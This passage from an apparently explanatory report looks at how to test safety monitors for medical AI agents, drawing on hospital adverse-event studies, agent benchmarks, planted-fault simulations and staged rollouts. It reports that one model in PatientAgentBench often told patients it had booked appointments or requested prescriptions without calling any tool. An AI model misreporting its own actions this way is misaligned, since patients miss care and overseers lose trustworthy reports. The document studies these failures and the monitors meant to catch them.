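The lead time is L − A. Suppose a patient needed her scan by day 80 and arranging one takes 14 days. An alarm on day 45 gives a lead time of 35 days, which is enough. An alarm on day 70 gives only 10 days, which is too short, yet both alarms would count as successes in the table. The reviewers should set L before they learn when the alarms came, because knowing the alarm times could influence their choice.

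Agent-level checks may do better on this measure. A check on the discharge summary can find an error on day 1, before anyone acts on it, while a monitor may not find a problem until a booking is overdue. Even for the 45 people both methods found, the agent-level warning could be the only one early enough to help.

If 50 of the monitor's 85 additional warnings came in time, the hospital could have protected at most 50 more people per 10,000. The number would be lower if staff ignored some alarms, as clinicians did in the trials of electronic triggers.

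Live alarms can also distort the count. If a nurse responds to an alarm and gets the scan done, the patient is not harmed, and a careless analysis would count the successful warning as a false alarm. Researchers can avoid this by running both checks on closed records, where nobody can respond. To learn whether the alarms prevent harm, researchers have to send them for a randomly chosen group of patients and not for the rest.

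A trial of 10,000 patients may be large enough to compare what the checks find but too small to show that the alarms reduce harm. With 5,000 patients in each group, about 100 would be harmed without the alarms. If staff prevented harm to all 25 people who got an additional warning in time, 75 would be harmed with the alarms. That difference would just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. A trial would need about 22,000 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

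### Record review and incident reports

The nearest real comparison comes from hospitals, and it predates today's AI agents. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, applied three methods to the same 795 patients, whom three US hospitals had admitted in October 2004:

- **The Global Trigger Tool.** Trained staff search a patient's whole chart for clues such as an antidote or an abrupt order to stop a drug. They investigate each clue, and a doctor confirms any harm.
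- **Patient Safety Indicators.** A program searches discharge codes for complications.
- **Voluntary reports.** Hospital staff report incidents themselves.

The methods found 393 adverse events. Record review with the trigger tool accounted for 354, the automated indicators for 35 and voluntary reports for 4. These counts add up to 393, so either no two methods found the same event or each event was counted under only one method. Although the indicators accounted for far fewer events than record review, each accounted for four of the eight events in which patients died.

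At one hospital, a team led by doctors also reviewed each patient's full record, including earlier and later care. Measured against that review, the trigger tool found 94.9 per cent of the harmed patients, the indicators found 5.8 per cent, and voluntary reports found none.

The fuller review was done separately from the trigger tool but relied on many of the same charts, so both would miss harm that nobody recorded. Classen and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are probably minimums. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the tool, partly funded the study, and all the authors had ties to the institute.

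Other studies have found a similar gap between record review and voluntary reporting. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 960 records from a Swedish hospital over four years and found 271 adverse events, only 17 of which (6.3 per cent) were in the voluntary reporting system. *Adverse events identified by a trigger tool as indicators of patient safety* (Pierdevara, Porcel-Gálvez and Eiras, 2025), a Portuguese study of 360 records, also found significantly more events by record review than in voluntary reports.

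The Swedish study started with events from the record review and looked for matching reports, so it can't show how many harms appeared in reports but not in the review (the equivalent of the 15 in the worked example). But it does support following patients after they leave hospital. In 40 of the 197 patients with an adverse event, the harm happened during the stay but became apparent only after discharge, within 30 days.

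US government investigators came closer to an independent count. The health department's Office of Inspector General identified harm among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded those events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the answers covered 266 events. The hospitals had captured 94 of them (35 per cent) and missed 49 per cent, and the status of the other 16 per cent was unclear. TechTarget reports that the equivalent study in 2012 found that hospitals had missed 86 per cent.

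HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) attributes many of the missed events to narrow definitions of harm. In 46 per cent of the missed events, staff had not considered what happened to be harm. A hospital that checked its reporting system against its own definition could therefore have concluded that it was catching nearly all harm.

Finding harm also led to few improvements. The investigators had enough information about 48 of the captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of those, and 11 investigations led to changes such as staff training.

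### What the hospital studies mean for AI

These studies are only indirect evidence about AI. Voluntary reports depend on busy people deciding to write them, whereas an agent-level check can run automatically on every output, so it should catch far more than 1 or 6 per cent of what a full review finds. The trigger tool also relies on human judgement, while a person-level monitor finds only violations of properties that somebody has written down. Most of the studies' records came from single hospitals, so they provide little evidence about harms that arise between organisations.

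The definition of harm also differs. Under the trigger tool, harm means physical injury that medical care caused or contributed to. A drug reaction clearly fits that definition, but a cancer diagnosed late because a scan was never done may not.

The comparison is most relevant where hospitals rely on incident reports to learn about AI failures. In an analysis cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 16 per cent of 266 reports about medical devices that use machine learning described actual harm. Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from these reports without knowing how many times the devices were used, and that number is unknown. If staff report AI failures as rarely as they report other adverse events, most of the failures will go uncounted.

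The hospital studies also give some idea of whether a precision of 25 per cent is realistic. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025), a review of 100 studies, reports an average precision of 54.5 per cent for the Global Trigger Tool, with sensitivity of 86.6 per cent and specificity of 68.2 per cent. Only about one in eight of the studies that used the tool reported such figures.

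As with NarxCare's overdose score, precision depends on how common the outcome is. About a third of admissions in Classen and colleagues' study involved an adverse event, compared with 2 per cent of the invented nodule patients. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the tool's precision among the nodule patients would be

(0.02 × 0.866) / (0.02 × 0.866 + 0.98 × 0.318) ≈ 5 per cent.

The hypothetical monitor had to leave about 96 per cent of unharmed patients unflagged to reach 25 per cent. That is plausible for a rule that checks for one specific missing scan, but would be hard for a broad search for signs of harm.

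### When finishing the task fails the patient

Recent tests of medical AI agents show why the choice of agent-level check matters. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from four families as assistants that talk to patients and act on their behalf. Each model handled the same 1,200 invented cases, with 15 tools for tasks such as booking appointments and requesting repeat prescriptions. Another model played the patient, who had a medical history and a personality, for up to 15 turns.

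Two models then scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on six measures, with 3 as the pass mark. Task completion measured whether the agent had dealt with the patient's request. Triage quality measured whether it had asked the right questions and directed the patient to the right level of care.

| Model | Passed on task completion | Passed on triage quality |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 88% |
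| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93% | 32% |

The table includes the highest and lowest pass rates among the ten models on both measures. The paper illustrates the difference between the measures with two hypothetical agents that get the same request and both use their tools correctly. The first books an appointment without asking how severe the symptoms are. Only the second protects the patient, by asking about severity, recognising a risk from the patient's medicines and arranging an urgent remote consultation.

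In a more basic failure, Qwen3-Next-80B often told patients that it had booked an appointment or requested a prescription when it had not called any tool. The judges could identify these false claims because they had a record of every tool call. A person-level monitor could detect the same failure from the missing booking.

The scores may be biased because the two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also took the top two places overall. They didn't know which model they were scoring, but they could still have favoured answers that resembled their own. Clinicians scored 75 of the conversations. On each measure, the judges came within one point of the clinicians' average in 79 to 93 per cent of cases, but a single point can separate a pass from a fail. Cases with little to triage got a 4 by default, so the pass rates may overstate how well the agents handle patients who need triage.

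These weaknesses alone probably don't explain the large gap between task completion and triage. But *PatientAgentBench* is an agent-level evaluation, since it covers one agent in one conversation. It uses the patient's circumstances to judge the agent, much as context-aware judges do for ordinary replies. Comparing a person-level monitor with an agent-level test of task completion alone would exaggerate the monitor's benefit, because a good triage test might also find some of the patients the monitor finds.

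High completion rates also depend on the task. In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), which gives agents harder work with scans and patient records, the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, succeeded on 57.3 per cent of tasks. On these tasks, checking only whether the agent finished the job would find many failures.

None of these studies runs both person-level and agent-level checks on several AI agents handling the same people. Mirto and colleagues' map of 262 papers sorts them by topic and approach, so it doesn't show whether anyone has done this. Liu and Liu wrote in November 2026 that whether their own framework improves on established safeguards is an open empirical question. Controlled trials are scarce throughout the field. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models. Of these, 1,048 used real patient data, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised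 trials.

### Planting faults in a simulation

Researchers can make a start without putting patients at risk. They can run several agents in a simulated hospital, plant faults, and apply both kinds of check to the same invented patients. Because they planted the faults, they know what went wrong and can work out who should have been harmed. For the nodule patient's four systems, some of the results might be:

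| Planted fault | Agent-level checks | Person-level monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer's request for a document goes unanswered | All pass | Warns on day 45 that no booking is approved |
| The summary tells her to stop a medicine she needs | The summary fails | Reports nothing, because the scan takes place |
| The hospital files a stranger's scan under her name | All pass | Reports nothing, because the scan appears complete |
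| Her scan record is lost in transmission | All pass | Raises a false alarm |

Liu and Liu recommend planting two kinds of problem. Some come from outside the agent, such as a patient who gets worse or can't be reached. Others come from the agent's own earlier actions, such as a mistaken note that later decisions rely on, or a series of reasonable steps that leaves fewer ways to correct the patient's care. Most tests of single answers would miss the second kind.

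A simulation can show which faults each check finds and how quickly, but not how many real people those faults harm, because the researchers choose how often each fault occurs. The monitor would do very well if most of the planted faults were unanswered requests, and badly if most were errors in summaries. Liu and Liu also caution that simulations provide evidence about mechanisms but don't establish that care is safe in general.

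### Interrupting the agent

Another test measures whether people can use a warning. Researchers stop the agent partway through a case and ask a clinician to take over. Liu and Liu suggest some interruptions at random moments and others when the patient's care is close to needing human review. They would compare clinicians who have:

- the patient's record alone;
- the record and the agent's raw history;
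- the record and a structured handover;
- the record and a structured handover, plus support for working out the patient's current situation.

The researchers then measure how long the clinician takes to accept responsibility, which outstanding obligations she recognises and how good her next decisions are. Some clinicians should already know the case and others should be new to it, since a night-shift nurse may never have met the patient. Handovers between two clinicians are a useful comparison because they also lose information.

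These tests help to estimate R, the response time, rather than count how many harms a monitor finds. If nurses typically need four days to reconstruct what the scheduler did and another ten to arrange a scan, a warning with a week's lead time comes too late, however accurate it is.

### Introducing the checks in stages

After simulation, Liu and Liu propose starting in shadow mode, in which software runs on live data without affecting care. This would show how a monitor handles late records and mismatched names, and how many false alarms it raises. The researchers might also learn that a real patient has been forgotten, which creates an ethical problem. They should agree beforehand to tell her clinician about any serious alarm, and then analyse her case separately.

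In the next stage, researchers give agents limited authority over real patients, with criteria set in advance for expanding, restricting or stopping the trial. If clinics start using the monitor at different times in random order, as the Veterans Health Administration's medical centres did with case reviews, researchers can compare patients with and without it. This is the stage that can show whether a monitor prevents harm. Researchers also have to measure workload and unnecessary alarms, because a monitor could reduce missed scans by taking nurses away from other patients.

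Liu and Liu make two predictions that such studies could refute. The first is that a shrinking recovery margin predicts failures, such as late escalation, better than the severity of the illness and the agent's task scores do. The second is that their safeguards lead to fewer of those failures than established safeguards do, without too many unnecessary escalations or too much extra work. They accept that if large enough studies fail to find either effect, the framework or its implementation would need rethinking.

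### Comparing with patients managed by people

Some faults may become apparent only after agents have handled thousands of patients. Suppose that in every month since launch, 3 per cent of the patients whose follow-up an agent manages have had an overdue scan. A hospital that compares the agent only with the agent's past performance will find nothing unusual. But if only 1 per cent of similar patients managed by people have an overdue scan, the agent may have had a fault from the start.

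Liu and Liu therefore recommend comparing patients managed by agents with patients managed by people over the same period, where feasible. The comparison should allow for differences in how ill the patients are, because hospitals often give software the simpler cases, which could make a faulty agent look as safe as a nurse. Comparing several hospitals can also help distinguish a fault in a shared model from a problem with one hospital's procedures.

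A worse result among the agent's patients doesn't prove that the agent caused it. Liu and Liu would treat it as a reason to investigate and, if the pattern is serious or persistent, to restrict the agent before anyone has established the cause. The hospital should also contact the patients who are overdue, since many could still benefit from a scan.

This kind of surveillance may get harder as agents spread. If a hospital hands most routine follow-up to agents, the patients its staff still manage will tend to be unusual, and statistical adjustment may not make the two groups comparable. Hospitals that want a human-managed comparison group will find it easiest to set one up while their agents are new.
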